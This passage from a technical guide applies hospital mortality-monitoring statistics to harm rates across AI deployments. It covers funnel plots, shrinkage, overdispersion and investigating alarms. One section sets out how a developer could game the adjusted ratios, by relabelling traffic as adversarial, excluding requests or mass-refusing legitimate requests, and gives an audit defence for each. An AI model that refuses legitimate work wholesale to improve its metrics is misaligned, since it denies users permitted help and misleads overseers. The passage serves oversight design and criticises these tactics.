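The approximate limits are unreliable when few harms are expected, because counts are whole numbers and high counts are more common than a symmetrical curve predicts. With 2 expected harms, the upper 95 percent limit is 4.8. A deployment at the reference rate will have 5 or more harms about 5.3 percent of the time, instead of the intended 2.5 percent. Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, calculated these probabilities for expected counts up to 10,000. For expected counts up to 50, the median chance of a false alarm above the upper 99.8 percent limit was 0.21 percent instead of the intended 0.1 percent. Above 100, it was at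 most 0.13 percent.

Below about 100 expected harms, the developer should read the limits directly from the Poisson distribution. With 10 expected harms, the chance of more than 16 is 2.7 percent and of more than 17 is 1.4 percent, so a limit that allows at most 2.5 percent flags 18 or more. Seaton and Manktelow warn against using the "exact" confidence interval instead, because it gives the true rates that fit an observed count, while a funnel limit gives the counts to expect from a known rate. With up to 50 expected harms, using the interval to set the upper 95 percent limit typically flags only 1.2 percent of deployments at the reference rate.

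### How many dots to expect outside

In England, HQIP's *Detection and Management of Outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017) treats a hospital more than two standard deviations from the target as an "alert" and one more than three away as an "alarm". If 200 deployments all had the reference rate, an average of about 10 would fall outside the 95 percent limits (about two standard deviations) by chance, and 0.4 would fall outside the 99.8 percent limits (about three).

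In real comparisons, some outliers are true and others are due to chance. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, plotted changes in rates of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, at 168 English hospital trusts. Sixteen trusts were outside the 95 percent limits, compared with 8.4 expected by chance. They also criticize HealthGrades, an American rating system that uses 90 percent limits and puts 10 to 15 percent of hospitals in each extreme category. Chance alone would put 5 percent in each, so between a third and a half of those labels are probably false.

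A developer can widen the limits to allow for the number of comparisons. The strictest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of deployments, which makes true outliers hard to detect. A milder method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged deployments that are false alarms. HQIP also gives an argument for using neither method: each hospital is judged individually against the target, and the result affects only that hospital. That argument is weaker for a team that must investigate every flag.

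### Shrinking small deployments toward the average

A funnel plot shows which ratios chance could explain, but it doesn't estimate the true ratio of a small deployment. A hierarchical model does this by using information from all the deployments. It has two levels:

1. Each deployment has a true ratio. These vary around 1 according to a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that never goes below zero, with a variance of 1/a.
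2. The number of harms in a deployment follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to its true ratio times its expected count.

Combining the two levels gives a simple estimate of the true ratio:

shrunken ratio = (observed + a) / (expected + a)

Shrinkage has the same effect as adding a constant, a, to both the observed and the expected number of harms. With a = 20, a deployment with 6 harms against 2 expected has its ratio of observed to expected harms fall from 3.00 to 26/22, or 1.18. For a deployment with 600 harms against 400 expected, the ratio falls only from 1.50 to 620/420, or 1.48, so the larger deployment now has the higher ratio.

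If the model is right, the shrunken estimates are more accurate on average. With 2 expected harms, the raw ratio is typically off by 0.71 and the shrunken one by 0.21. However, an estimate of 1 for every deployment would typically be off by only 0.22, so we learn almost nothing about an individual deployment when we expect 2 harms. With 400 expected harms, the typical error is about 0.05 with or without shrinkage.

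### Estimating a from the spread

The developer can estimate a by comparing the spread of the ratios with the spread that chance would produce. If every deployment has the same expected count E, then:

variance of the ratios = 1/E + 1/a

The first term is chance and the second is the true variation. Suppose 50 deployments each have 100 expected harms, and the variance of their ratios is 0.06. Chance accounts for 0.01, which leaves 0.05, so a is 1/0.05, or 20. For deployments of different sizes, the corresponding formula is:

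1/a = Σ [(observed − expected)² − expected] / Σ expected²

If the result is zero or negative, the data show no variation beyond chance, and the model shrinks every ratio to 1.

With few deployments, the estimate of a is imprecise. If the variance of 0.06 came from 10 deployments instead of 50, values of a from about 13 to 46 would be plausible. A single extreme deployment can also distort the estimate. If one of the 50 had a ratio of 3, the estimate would fall from 20 to about 8.

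Hospital data give an idea of the range. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, used a similar model on deaths at hospitals in England and Wales. The standard deviation of the true log ratios was 0.38 for heart surgery and 0.18 for procedures to open blocked coronary arteries, which correspond to an a of roughly 7 and 31. A second hierarchical model, fitted to individual heart surgery patients instead of hospital totals, gave 0.28, which corresponds to about 13. These two reasonable models of the same heart surgery patients would shrink the small deployment's ratio of 3.00 to 1.44 and 1.27 respectively.

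### The dispute over small, dangerous deployments

Shrinkage is accurate on average, but a safety team may care most about the exceptions. Suppose the small deployment really produces three times the expected harm, perhaps because the customer has switched off a safety filter. With a = 20 and 2 expected harms a quarter, its shrunken ratio would take about ten quarters to reach 2.00. By then it would have produced about 60 harms instead of the expected 20.

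The case for shrinkage is that most small deployments with a ratio of 3 are not really that bad. A deployment at the reference rate has a 1.7 percent chance of 6 or more harms when 2 are expected, so among 100 such deployments, one or two would look this dangerous by luck. HQIP notes that hierarchical models give fewer false positives but more false negatives, and accepts that trade-off.

The result depends heavily on whether the small deployment belongs to the same population as the others. Under a gamma distribution with a = 20, the probability of a true ratio above 3 is less than one in a billion. That may be reasonable for deployments that differ in small ways, but not if one might have a broken filter, because the model would then treat evidence of the broken filter as chance variation.

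Pavlou and colleagues found this disagreement in data from 41 heart surgery hospitals. A funnel plot with widened limits flagged one hospital for high mortality, but neither hierarchical model did. Nobody can tell from these data whether that hospital was worse or just unlucky.

Funnel plots also miss poor performers. In *The Importance of Integrating Clinical Relevance and Statistical Significance*, Lindmark, van Rompaye and colleagues (2016) simulated outcomes for stroke patients at 76 Swedish hospitals and did not apply shrinkage. The usual rule, which compares a 95 percent confidence interval with the national average, caught only 25 percent of the hospitals with above-average risk and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. Requiring 75 percent confidence caught 57 percent and wrongly flagged 7 percent. Some of the missed hospitals were barely above average, but requiring 75 percent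 confidence still missed more than half when they looked only for hospitals at least 20 percent above average.

A developer can report the shrunken ratio along with the probability that the true ratio is dangerously high, such as above 1.5. With a = 20, the data raise that probability for the small deployment from 2 percent to about 9 percent. That could justify a closer look, even though the shrunken ratio of 1.18 seems harmless. In any case, someone could read all six harmful outputs.

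### Four mortality ratios from one model

Hospitals that agree on a hierarchical model can still calculate a mortality ratio from it in several ways. Mohammed, Manktelow and Hofer (2012), in *Comparison of four methods for deriving hospital standardised mortality ratios*, compared four and found significant differences. The subtlest is whether a method estimates how an average patient would fare at different hospitals or how a given hospital's own patients would fare at an average hospital. They see no obvious choice between the two, and think that until the issue is resolved, it remains questionable how far anyone can safely compare hospitals on mortality.

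Suppose a hospital doubles every patient's odds of death. A patient with a 2 percent risk then has a 3.9 percent risk, almost twice as high, but a patient with a 50 percent risk has a 67 percent risk, only a third higher. So if the hospital treats mostly high-risk patients, it will look better when judged on its own patients than on average ones.

This difference nearly disappears when harm is rare. Doubling the odds raises a risk of 200 per 100,000 to 399, and a risk of 2 per 100,000 to 4, so the ratio is about 2.0 for any traffic mix. As with indirect ratios, this consistency across mixes holds only if a deployment raises the odds by the same factor for every kind of request. For AI, the choice between the raw and the shrunken harm count will usually matter more than this difference, as with the ratios of 3.00 and 1.18.

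### When many deployments fall outside the limits

In the earlier example of 50 deployments with 100 expected harms each, about 40 percent would fall outside the 95 percent limits. Statisticians call this excess spread overdispersion. A quick way to measure it is to average (observed − expected)² / expected, which should give a value close to 1 if the spread is due to chance alone. The value is 6 in this example and was 4.39 in the heart surgery data.

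It is unlikely that 40 percent of deployments are independently failing. HQIP gives limited risk adjustment and variable data quality as important explanations. For AI, the risk model may omit a factor that differs between deployments, such as how vulnerable their users are, or the harm classifier may make more errors in one region's language. Deployments of one model can also differ in their tools, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to search affects a model's output.

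The developer should therefore look for what the outlying deployments have in common. It can compare each one with similar deployments, such as other coding tools or companion apps, and replay its requests on the reference version to check the risk model. If the reference version, with its reference settings, produces no more harm than predicted, the customer's settings may be causing the excess. In that case, adjusting for those settings would hide a real danger.

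Changing the risk model can make outliers disappear without improving the risk adjustment. In *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model*, a study of Japanese intensive care units, many units were outside the three-standard-deviation limits under most of the recalibrated models, but not under a hierarchical one. The hierarchical model may have adjusted for risk better. But if its predictions included each unit's own effect on mortality, a bad unit would have raised its own expected number of deaths, which would make it look less like an outlier.

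If the spread remains after these checks, the developer can widen the limits by multiplying the chance variance by the overdispersion factor (the multiplicative method) or by adding the true variance, 1/a, to the chance variance (the additive method).

| Expected harms | Chance only | Multiplied by 4.39 | With 1/20 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±62% | ±130% | ±76% |
| 100 | ±20% | ±41% | ±48% |
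| 1,000 | ±6% | ±13% | ±44% |

The additive limits never narrow below about ±44 percent, however much traffic a deployment has. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a summary of Spiegelhalter's research, describes them as tending toward parallel lines. Significance's *Stafford Hospital* reports that the choice between two ways of setting limits for England's national mortality indicator significantly changed the number of outlying trusts.

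Widening the limits can hide serious harm. The deployment with 600 harms against 400 expected is far outside the original 99.8 percent limits. Under the additive method, it falls inside the widened 99.8 percent limits and only just outside the widened 95 percent limits. An alarm therefore becomes an alert, even though the deployment still had 200 more harms than expected.

Hospital records suggest that this happens in practice. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) covers 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years. Only 4 of 877 yearly results were above the widened 99.8 percent limits, while another 94 were above the 95 percent limits but inside the widened ones. Some units had high mortality ratios year after year without ever crossing the widened limits.

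Real differences between units remained even among results inside the original 95 percent limits. For two patients with similar predicted risk in two randomly chosen units, the odds of death were typically 13 percent higher in one unit than in the other. Termorshuizen and colleagues caution that imperfect risk adjustment could explain some of this variation.

A developer should widen the limits only for a reason it can state, such as a known difference between customers that it can't yet measure. As a safeguard, Pavlou and colleagues suggest setting the tolerable variation from historical data and publishing it before the analysis. Otherwise, a few dangerous deployments can increase the estimated spread and so avoid being flagged. In the example of 50 deployments, the one with a ratio of 3 would widen the additive 95 percent limits for all of them from ±48 to ±73 percent. The developer should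 also keep the original limits on the plot, so that readers can see which deployments fall outside them but within the wider limits.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI researchers have begun to use related models, but mainly to compare scores on fixed tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 192 language models' results on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's traits together with each question's properties. Three traits explained most of the variation between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. About ten well-chosen questions were enough for several benchmarks.

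They also report that the method can detect when a provider has changed the model behind an interface, which could help explain why one deployment differs from the rest. But every model in such a comparison answers questions from the same benchmarks, so there are no differences in traffic mix to adjust for.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) is closer to the method described here. It compares models across several tasks using a beta-binomial model, which is the equivalent for proportions of the gamma-Poisson model. In a simulation with three tasks, this reduced the noise from the task with few questions. The outcome was accuracy, not safety. There seems to be no published AI study that shrinks harm rates across live deployments, so the case for doing so is based on evidence from hospitals and on the mathematics.

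### Choosing a method by purpose

Spiegelhalter and colleagues distinguish three tasks of a health regulator: rating hospitals against a target, screening them to decide which to inspect, and watching continuously for new problems. A developer has similar tasks, and no single method suits all three.

| Purpose | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: which deployments need a closer look? | Funnel plot | Often misses small deployments that are dangerous |
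| Prediction: how much harm will each deployment produce next quarter? | Shrunken estimates | Understates the risk of unusual deployments |
| Change over time: has this deployment become worse? | Risk-adjusted CUSUM | Slow when harms are few |

The predicted number of harms for the small deployment next quarter is about 2.4 (1.18 × 2) using the shrunken ratio, compared with 6 using the raw ratio. A team could use these predictions to decide how many reviewers each region needs.

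Funnel plots are a poor substitute for a CUSUM because they compare results only after a period ends. Hubig and colleagues report that Germany's yearly hospital comparisons can leave up to a year and a half between an event and any intervention.

The CUSUM needs a deployment's own baseline to detect change, because a deployment that has always had a ratio of 1.5 would keep raising alarms against the shared one. But a baseline from a single lucky period is too low. Taunton and Somerset, an English hospital trust, had 37 MRSA cases in one year and 23 in the next, and the 23 became the baseline for its reduction targets. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, and failed its target in three of the next four years. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend averaging several periods or, if those data aren't available, shrinking the baseline. If the small deployment had no harms in its first quarter, its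 raw baseline would be zero, which would imply that later harms were impossible. The shrunken baseline would be 20/22 of the usual expected count, or about 1.8 harms a quarter. The funnel plot should still use the shared reference rates, because a deployment that was dangerous from the start will look normal against its own baseline.

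## How adjusted harm rates can be gamed

When an observed-to-expected ratio determines which deployments are investigated, the people who calculate it have a reason to keep it low. In the later week of the running example, when the harm rate in other languages had risen, there were 792 harms against 708 expected, a ratio of 1.12. A developer that wants a ratio of 1.00 can prevent 84 harms, leave 84 out of the observed count, or add 84 to the expected count.

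Relabelling requests can raise the expected count without any change in the system's behavior. An adversarial prompt has an expected risk of 200 per 100,000 and a routine English request has a risk of 2 per 100,000, so relabelling about 42,000 routine requests as adversarial, 0.4 percent of the week's traffic, would add the 84 to the expected count. Hospitals have been able to do something similar for as long as they have reported adjusted death rates, and researchers still disagree about how often hospitals have done so.

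### Sicker patients on paper in New York

Green and Wintfeld (1995) studied the early years of New York's public reports on coronary bypass surgery. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) reproduces Green and Wintfeld's figures for the share of patients recorded with each risk factor.

| Risk factor | 1989 | 1991 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renal failure | 0.4% | 2.8% | 7-fold |
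| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% | 4.5-fold |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% | 2.5-fold |
| Unstable angina | 14.9% | 21.8% | 1.5-fold |
| Low ejection fraction (a weakly pumping heart) | 18.9% | 22.2% | 1.2-fold |

Kidney failure is very unlikely to have become seven times as common among these patients in two years. Green and Wintfeld suggested that some hospitals had exaggerated their patients' risks to raise their expected deaths. Chassin and colleagues replied in 1996 that most of the rise came from new definitions and from 1989 under-recording that the program had found and corrected. They added that the figures then stabilized. The table fits either explanation. Ejection fraction rose least, and because it is a measurement, it leaves less room for both exaggeration and a change of definition.

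More direct evidence of bad data comes from Hannan and colleagues, who worked on the New York program and found some inflated risk factors and some missing cases in which the patient had died. Normand and Shahian (2007), in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*, describe another way to keep a death out of the published results. If a state reports only bypass operations done alone, a surgeon who expects a bad outcome can add a trivial second procedure, such as closing a small hole in the heart, which moves the case into an unpublished category. Massachusetts closed this gap by counting that combination as an ordinary bypass.

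Massachusetts also checked the records behind its first report, which covered 4,603 bypass operations in 2002. Three senior surgeons reviewed 724 charts, focusing on the items that most affected expected deaths, and made 835 changes. That number doesn't show how many of the errors had made a hospital's results look better than they were.

For the state's later reports on procedures to open blocked coronary arteries, hospitals could ask to exclude a patient as an "exceptional risk". Expert reviewers accepted only 7 of 26 such claims in 2009 and 18 percent in the 2014 report. Some of the rejected claims may have been honest misreadings of the rules, but hospitals had little reason to make the opposite mistake of failing to claim an exclusion for a patient who qualified.

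### Palliative care in England

Palliative care aims at comfort instead of cure. A palliative code raises a patient's expected risk of death in the Dr Foster mortality ratio. HSJ, a British magazine for health service managers, reported evidence that Brian Jarman, who introduced the ratio, gave to the public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire in 2011. He said that palliative coding had shot up at three hospital trusts between the first and third quarters of 2008. By the end of that period it had reached about 30 percent of patients at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40 percent at George Eliot and 78 percent at Walsall. (These are probably shares of the patients who died, since no general hospital gives palliative care to most of its patients.)

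Jarman alleged a "concerted effort" to remove deaths from the trusts' records. The jump is strong evidence that coding practice changed, because the patients could not have changed that much in six months. New coding guidance or a new palliative care team could also cause a sudden rise, so the jump is weaker evidence of a motive.

England's newer national indicator, the SHMI, counts deaths in the hospital or within 30 days of discharge. According to *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026), the SHMI makes no adjustment for palliative care because trusts record such care differently. The health service publishes each trust's palliative coding rate next to the SHMI. Relabelling patients as palliative therefore no longer lowers the ratio, but a trust that cares for many dying patients will look worse than it should.

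### Better records lower the ratio too

Honest improvements in recording can have the same effect as manipulation. Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013), in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, applied one fixed risk model to five and a half years of English admissions. The SHMI fell 24 percent, from 1.12 to 0.85. Actual deaths fell from 4.7 to 4.0 per 100 admissions, while expected deaths rose from 3.9 to 4.5.

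Over the same years, the share of patients with other illnesses on record rose from 26 to 35 percent, which Jacques and colleagues think is more likely due to better recording than to sicker patients. When they left those illnesses out of the model, the fall was 18 percent instead of 24, so roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement depended on including them. Some of the remaining fall was probably due to better care, though the general population's death rate also fell by 10 percent.

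Hospitals know that how they record patients' conditions affects their ratios. A board paper from SWBHT (2018), a hospital trust in the English Midlands, notes that recording more of each patient's conditions could move its SHMI by up to 4 points and would make its data more accurate. *Risk-Adjusted Mortality* suggests that hospitals should teach doctors to document the conditions that raise predicted risk, to improve revenue and reputation. It also shows how to identify those conditions from the results of a risk-adjustment system. Of the 25 most influential conditions in each of two systems, 18 were the same. Following this advice would lower a hospital's ratio even if every diagnosis it recorded were true.

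Poor recording has the opposite effect. At the Princess Royal, one of the hospitals in the trust that Mohammed and Stevens studied, the ratio rose from 1.05 to 1.30 while the number of deaths stayed about the same. Staff had begun to record fewer conditions per patient, which lowered the expected deaths. Patients' average stay was getting longer, which doesn't suggest that they were healthier. Comparing recorded risk with something the coders don't control, such as length of stay, is also a useful check for exaggeration.

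Some evidence also suggests that manipulation isn't widespread. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that most English trusts seem to have changed their data after an alert about deaths from heart attacks or sepsis. But the changes raised the relative risk of death by 1 to 5 percent, which made the trusts look worse.

Intent matters less for the chart than for deciding whether to punish someone, because even accurate new records are not comparable with a reference period in which staff recorded less. Steiner and colleagues warned that surgeons could use subjective items to inflate a patient's prior risk, and they suggest leaving such items out of the score. An independent assessor can then consider them after an alarm.

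### Turning away the hardest cases

Doctors can also try to protect their figures by refusing patients who are likely to die. In surveys that Normand and Shahian cite, 63 percent of Pennsylvania heart surgeons said public report cards had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients. In a New York study, 62 percent of surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk patient in the past year because they feared public reporting.

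Treatment records partly support the surveys. In 2006 New York stopped counting heart attack patients in shock, whose hearts were too weak to supply the body, in its reports on artery-opening procedures. The share of these patients who had the procedure rose from 30.5 to 39.7 percent, and their death rate fell from 47.1 to 35.5 percent. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the chance of having the procedure rose by 28 percent in New York and by 9 percent in comparison states. Fear of a bad score may therefore have led to some deaths, although other differences between the states could explain part of the gap.

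Other evidence mostly shows that surgeons don't benefit from avoiding high-risk patients. In New York from 1990 to 1992, 15.88 percent of high-risk bypass patients died, compared with 1.96 percent of the others. After risk adjustment, the rates were almost equal, at 2.94 and 3.02 percent. A national study of 494,955 bypass patients found an observed-to-expected mortality ratio of 0.80 in the hospitals with the riskiest patients. Shahian and colleagues argue from such results that risk adjustment protects surgeons well when they accept these patients, though Shahian helped to build the risk model used in the national study. A surgeon who doesn't trust the model may still refuse high-risk patients. Shahian and colleagues accept that avoidance happens, and find the evidence stronger for artery-opening procedures than for surgery.

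After Massachusetts began public reporting in 2003, the share of artery-opening procedures done on patients in shock fell from 2.28 to 1.29 percent in two years. To reassure doctors, the state added a "compassionate use" label to its risk model for patients in a coma or close to death, and the share rose to 1.7 percent by 2007. The label raised a patient's predicted odds of death about 27-fold, which made it tempting to overuse. Reviewers rejected 29 percent of the claims for it in 2009. The adversarial label has the same problem, because a label with enough weight to make comparisons fair can also distort them if it is overused.

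### Six routes for an AI developer

The routes in the table carry the hospital cases over to AI by argument.

| Route | Trace it leaves | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Label more traffic as adversarial | Expected count rises while the crude rate doesn't; harm rate among "attacks" falls | Someone other than the developer runs a fixed labeller; audits of sampled labels |
| Choose a lenient reference period | Ratios below 1 in the neighboring periods | Register the dates and the reason before monitoring starts |
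| Refit the risk model after a bad month | Expected count jumps on the day of the refit | Frozen model; refits only on a registered schedule |
| Exclude products or users | Fewer requests in the chart than in billing records | Publish every exclusion, with its requests and harms |
| Change the harm definition or classifier | Harms drop on the day of the change | Score the same outputs with both versions; outside reviewers label a sample |
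| Refuse whole groups of legitimate requests | Refusals jump in some strata | Report refusal rates by stratum; audit sampled refusals |

Relabelling is probably the easiest form of gaming to catch. In the opening example, the 42,000 extra requests would make up about 17 percent of all requests labelled adversarial. An auditor who read 100 random requests with that label would find about 17 that the original labeller had called routine. The harm rate in the stratum would also fall from 200 to 165 per 100,000. Checking labels takes far less reading than checking for missed harms, because the false labels have to be in the stratum where they raise the expected count most.

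Gaming through a lenient reference period is harder to prove, since even an honest developer has to choose a period. Suppose a small service has five past periods, each with about 100 expected harms and no real change between them. The worst of the five will have about 112 harms by chance. If the developer uses that period as the reference, the other four will have an average ratio of about 0.87, so publishing the ratios for neighboring periods would expose the choice.

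A developer can refit the model gradually, as with the rolling baseline described earlier, or by adding a new characteristic. Steiner and colleagues recommend adding a risk factor if it explains a consistent difference between predicted and actual deaths. This is sensible, but a developer that searches through enough characteristics after an alarm will find one that seems to explain it. The developer should therefore have to show that the new characteristic also predicts harm in data from before the alarm, or in requests replayed through the reference version.

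Excluding requests from the count also removes the harms they caused. In the later week, all the excess harms came from other languages. If the developer called those languages "experimental" and left them out, it would have 540 harms against 540 expected, for a ratio of 1.00. Smaller exclusions, such as test accounts or a product about to close, can seem reasonable. A developer that reports only its chat product could also imitate the bypass surgeons by adding a trivial tool to risky conversations and counting them as agent tasks. The American heart surgery registry checks for missing cases by comparing hospitals' submissions with bills to Medicare. In 2012 the comparison suggested that hospitals had submitted about 98 percent of their cases. An auditor could likewise compare the requests counted in the chart with the developer's billing or server records.

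Changing the classifier can lower the ratio by itself. If a narrower definition of harm excluded 10 percent of the later week's 792 harms and the developer kept the old reference rates, the ratio would fall from 1.12 to 1.01.

Unlike the other ways of gaming the adjusted rate, refusing legitimate requests does reduce the number of harmful outputs. It also lowers the ratio more than turning away patients lowers a surgeon's, because a refused request still counts toward the AI system's expected harms, while a patient who is turned away is left out of both the surgeon's actual and expected deaths. Refusing a random half of all requests in other languages would prevent 126 harms and lower the ratio from 1.12 to 0.94, but it would mean refusing 1.4 million requests, about 11,000 for every harm prevented.

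It is better to report refusal rates next to the ratio and have someone read a sample of the refused requests than to leave those requests out of the expected count. Leaving them out would give the developer no credit for refusing more attacks. Shahian and colleagues suggest the same for surgery, with other doctors reviewing the patients whom surgeons turned away.

### Who calculates, and what to publish

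Publishing the crude rate alongside the adjusted one exposes any method that manipulates the expected count. In the example, the crude rate would still be 7.92 per 100,000 after the relabelling. But a narrower harm definition, selective exclusions or mass refusals can lower the crude rate too. A developer can also publish the ratio with and without adjustment for a disputed characteristic, as Jacques and colleagues did for other illnesses.

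Registration in advance is useful only if outsiders can tell that the registered model is the one in use. The developer could give a copy to an auditor, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes if the file does. The auditor should compute the characteristics from the raw requests, because even the registered model will give the wrong expected count if the developer supplies inflated labels.

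One objection is that this disclosure would help attackers and compromise users' privacy. Attackers could use harm rates by language to find where the system is weakest, and the labeller's rules to write attacks that count as routine. Auditors who check labels would also have to read private conversations.

However, most of the defenses don't require public disclosure. A hash reveals nothing useful about the model, and an auditor can run the labeller without publishing its rules. The developer can publish refusal rates for broad strata and withhold the harm rates for attacks until it has fixed the weaknesses they reveal. Attackers can test different languages for themselves, so they probably learn little from broad figures.

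Privacy is a more serious concern, but medical reviewers have handled records at least as sensitive. The Massachusetts reviewers read patients' histories and progress notes, while the public saw only totals for each hospital. An AI auditor could work under similar confidentiality rules and read only a limited sample of conversations, with names and account details removed. Some conversations would still identify the user, so the developer would need to restrict who can read them and for how long.

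## Investigating an alarm and revising the safety argument

An alarm from a risk-adjusted chart means the system has produced more harm than the risk model predicted. The system may have become worse, but the excess could also come from requests that are riskier in ways the labels don't capture, from counting errors, or from chance. Treating the whole excess as worse performance is called the case-mix adjustment fallacy. It assumes the adjustment has removed every other cause, but a risk model can adjust only for accurately recorded characteristics.

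### How often a high ratio means poor care

Girling and colleagues (2012), in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, estimated how misleading the fallacy can be. Of the hospitals with the highest 2.5 percent of mortality ratios, they asked, how many are also among the worst 2.5 percent for preventable deaths? They answered with a mathematical model that uses four numbers:

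- the share of deaths that better care would have prevented (ξ), which an earlier study put at 6 percent
- how much the preventable death rate varies between hospitals, relative to its average (v = 0.4)
- how much the total death rate varies between hospitals, relative to its average (m = 0.2)
- the share of the variation in total death rates that risk adjustment explains (R² = 0.8)

Preventable deaths can then account for at most this share of the variation in mortality ratios:

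(ξ × v)² / (m² × (1 − R²))

With these values the share is about 7 percent. At most 9 percent of warnings based on the ratio would then correctly identify a hospital with very high preventable mortality, and at least 10 in 11 of the worst hospitals would go unnoticed. If 15 percent of deaths were preventable, up to 30 percent of warnings could be right. Richard Lilford, who conceived the study, said in a University of Birmingham press release that the ratios are a poor measure of quality unless more than a quarter of deaths are preventable.

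Reviews of patients' records also suggest that the preventable share of deaths is small. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), doctors reviewed 100 deaths at each of 34 English hospital trusts and judged 3.6 percent of the deaths probably avoidable. A trust with a mortality ratio of 1.15 would have an avoidable share only 0.3 percentage points higher than one with a ratio of 1.05, and even that difference could be chance. However, two doctors who reviewed the same death agreed only moderately well, and 100 deaths per trust is a small sample.

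A mortality alert helped to expose the poor care at the Mid Staffordshire trust. This is compatible with the argument in the press release that mortality ratios should not trigger inquiries like the one into that trust. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the alerts come from CUSUM charts of particular diagnoses and procedures, and Girling and colleagues expect narrower measures to work better than a ratio for a whole hospital. This one case also doesn't show how often alerts are correct.

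The 9 percent doesn't apply directly to AI. Most people who die in a hospital would have died anyway, whereas an AI system could have refused almost any request that led to a harmful output, so the preventable share is far higher. But a preventable harm doesn't necessarily mean the system has changed. If riskier users arrive, all the extra harms may be preventable even though the system behaves as it always did.

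An alarm is less reliable if it is based on classifier flags that no one has reviewed. In the earlier example of routine traffic, nine in ten flags were false positives, so real harms were hard to pick out among the flags, just as preventable deaths are hard to pick out among all deaths. An alarm is also less likely to reflect the system's behavior when the risk adjustment omits risk factors or traffic changes quickly.

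Chance also causes false alarms, even when the risk model is perfect. At 100,000 requests a week, a chart with R = 2 and a limit of 4.5 gives about 0.7 false alarms a year. If the harm rate doubles once every two years and the chart detects it each time, only about 42 percent of alarms will be real, compared with about 77 percent at a limit of 6.

### Where to look first

*Identifying variations in quality of care in Queensland hospitals* (Duckett, Coory and Sketcher-Baker, 2007) describes how the Australian state investigates alarms from the VLAD charts it used to monitor its 87 largest hospitals. Hospitals follow a "pyramid" of possible causes that Lilford, Mohammed and colleagues (2004) proposed. The causes at the wide base account for most of the variation and those at the top for the least, according to *The UK Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcome (OHCAO) project*. The table starts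 at the base and adds an AI version, which is based only on analogy with hospitals.

| Level | In a hospital | In an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Did staff record diagnoses and deaths correctly? | Are the request counts and logs right? Is the classifier the same version? |
| Case mix | Were patients sicker in ways the model omits? | Which strata have high ratios? Are there requests unlike those the risk model was fitted on? |
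| Structure or resources | Were there enough staff and equipment? | Did the tools, safety filters or other settings change? |
| Process | Did patients get the right treatment? | Did the system prompt change? |
| Individual | Did one clinician perform badly? | Does the model itself behave worse? |

Data errors alone can cause an alarm. In the later week of the running example, when the harm rate in other languages rose, there were 792 harms against 708 expected. If 84 of those 792 were duplicate entries caused by a logging fault, there would be no real excess. Mohammed and Stevens cite children's heart surgery in Oxford, where deaths looked unusually high because the national data were incomplete. Oxford's good records may have made it look worse than other hospitals.

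They also give an example of missing case mix. After the murders committed by Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, an analysis identified 11 other doctors whose patients died about as often as his. This was because many of their patients were dying in nursing homes. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a new customer that runs a crisis helpline, whose traffic the risk model treats as ordinary chat.

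Duckett and colleagues advise looking for a specific change around the time when a chart's line suddenly turns, and for an underlying problem when the line has sloped steadily. On a CUSUM chart, the developer can find the date when the sum was last at zero and compare it with its log of releases, prompt changes and classifier updates.

Queensland's first round of investigations found many coding problems, which frustrated hospitals and doctors. A data error can occur alongside a real decline in safety, so a developer should keep investigating after finding one. If double logging accounts for 30 of the 84 excess harms, the other 54 still need an explanation. The developer also shouldn't delay the later checks until the earlier ones are finished. If a new version came out two days before the alarm, the developer should start testing it while someone else checks the logs.

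### Running the same requests through both versions

Replaying the same requests through the old and new versions is the most decisive test of whether the new version is worse, because it removes differences in traffic. Both versions should run in the same replay setup, since setup differences caused the largest errors in OpenAI's replay study. People and classifiers should grade the responses without information about which version produced them.

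All 84 excess harms in the later week came from requests in other languages, where the harm rate was 9 per 100,000 instead of the reference rate of 6. Suppose the developer replays 2 million of those requests through each version and grades the responses correctly. The table gives two possible results.

| | Harms from the old version | Harms from the new version | New divided by old | 95% range |
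|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test clears the new version | 181 | 178 | 0.98 | 0.80 to 1.21 |
| The test does not clear it | 121 | 180 | 1.49 | 1.18 to 1.87 |

In the first case, both versions produce about 9 harms per 100,000, so going back to the old version would prevent almost none of the harm. The requests have become riskier than the risk model assumes. The test rules out the new version being 50 percent worse than the old one, but it could still be up to about 20 percent worse.

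In the second case, the old version produces about 6 harms per 100,000 on the same requests and the new one about 9. The requests are no riskier than expected, and the new version is worse. Going back to the old version would prevent about 84 harms a week.

A "version" here includes the system prompt, filters and tools. To find out which part is responsible, the developer can do a third run with the new model and the old system prompt. If that run produces about 120 harms, the new prompt is probably the cause, and the developer can restore the old prompt without withdrawing the model. If it produces about 180, the cause is the model or some other setting.

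For attacks, the developer should replay both old and new prompts, because of the bias described earlier.

### Attributing the change without a replay

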